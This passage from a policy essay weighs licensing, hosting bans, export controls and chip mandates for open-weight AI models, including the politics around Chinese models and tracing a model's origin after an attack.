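The government could require developers to get a licence before publishing weights. The case for a licence is stronger because weights can't be recalled once published, so testing can prevent a release but can't reverse it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a voluntary version. Leading developers would get antitrust protection so they could cooperate on security, and in return would publish capable models on a predictable schedule once the models passed independent risk evaluations.

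Denying an American company a licence to publish a model would not stop attackers from downloading a Chinese one, and Chinese open-weight models are now ahead of at least some American ones. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro is 84 days ahead of Amazon's Ergo. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the world towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. This objection to licensing will weaken if American developers start to publish models ahead of any from China.

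Another Just Security article argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

Rules for hosts would apply to foreign models too. MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail a safety assessment and to enforce the ban through websites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Critics usually reply that copies spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that attackers must get the weights somewhere and need computers to run them, and that American law can reach many of the companies that supply either one.

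MacCarthy is probably right about most users, since few own an eight-chip server. But the memory calculation supports his critics on the threat from a determined group, which could download the weights before the ban and run them on one or two of its own machines. MacCarthy concedes that offshore hosts are a gap and wants to close it by cooperating with China.

Since 2025, the administration has considered options including an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, thinks regulators could create enough legal risk to deter regulated businesses from using Chinese models, but should avoid scaring off the largest cloud companies, because start-ups would then turn to "sketchier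 providers". That shift would also hurt investigators, who are more likely to get useful records from a large American company than from an obscure one abroad.

The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* relays a New York Times report that senior officials also considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. The cloud ban might not keep Chinese open models off American clouds. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, so a cloud company could host it without doing business with Z.ai. To stop that, the government would have to ban hosting the model.

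The administration backed away from broad measures after technology companies protested. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that officials preferred to ban particular models. By November they were considering an even milder measure that would require American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the idea but said risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

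Both sides have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, reportedly pushed for limits on Chinese rivals, citing national security. But OpenAI also signed a public letter against regulating open weights. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta opposed the limits. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". Nearly 200 American start-ups also oppose a ban on Chinese open-weight models because it could raise their costs and reduce competition.

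Some of the opposition is about security. Open-weight models let organizations keep sensitive data on their own machines, as Hugging Face did when it used one to analyse the July breach. AISI says some of its safety research depends on access to weights. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

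After a disaster involving an open-weight model, closed developers would have a commercial reason to support rules on releasing and hosting models, since those rules would mostly burden their competitors. A chip mandate for American data centres would burden closed developers too. Nvidia would probably fight both. This suggests that the industry would be more divided over release and hosting rules than over a broad chip mandate, so those rules would have a better chance of passing.

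### When nobody knows where the model came from

Investigators may recover traces of an AI agent without learning which model it used. Even if they recover the model, they may not be able to tie it to a single country. Developers often build new models from open-weight ones, and Mondaq reports that Alibaba's Qwen models are the base for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. Cursor, an American coding company, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, a Chinese model. A White House official has accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, of distilling Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3. A criminal could therefore use a Chinese model that was trained partly on an American model's outputs and then modified by someone in a third country.

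If the model's origin stayed unknown, the government could not order its developer to act or decide which country's models to ban. It could still give orders to the hospitals and to companies the attack had passed through, such as cloud and internet providers. Cloud identity checks and stronger hospital defences would make sense whatever model the attacker had used. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the government ordered pipeline companies to strengthen their defences.

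A chip mandate doesn't depend on the model's origin either, and its supporters could make that a selling point. But if nobody knew where the agent had run, supporters would have to argue for covering chips in America as well as exported ones. The only chip bill close to passing excludes chips in America.

Politicians might also blame someone before investigators had identified the culprit. Suspicion of China would help the export bills, as it did in 2026 without any AI attack. If suspicion fell on an American company, the Kill Switch Act would be the obvious bill to revive. Companies would have reason to encourage theories that blamed someone else. OpenAI could point out that anyone can download a Chinese model and remove its safeguards. Meta or Nvidia could reply that most of the known break-ins of 2026 involved closed models.
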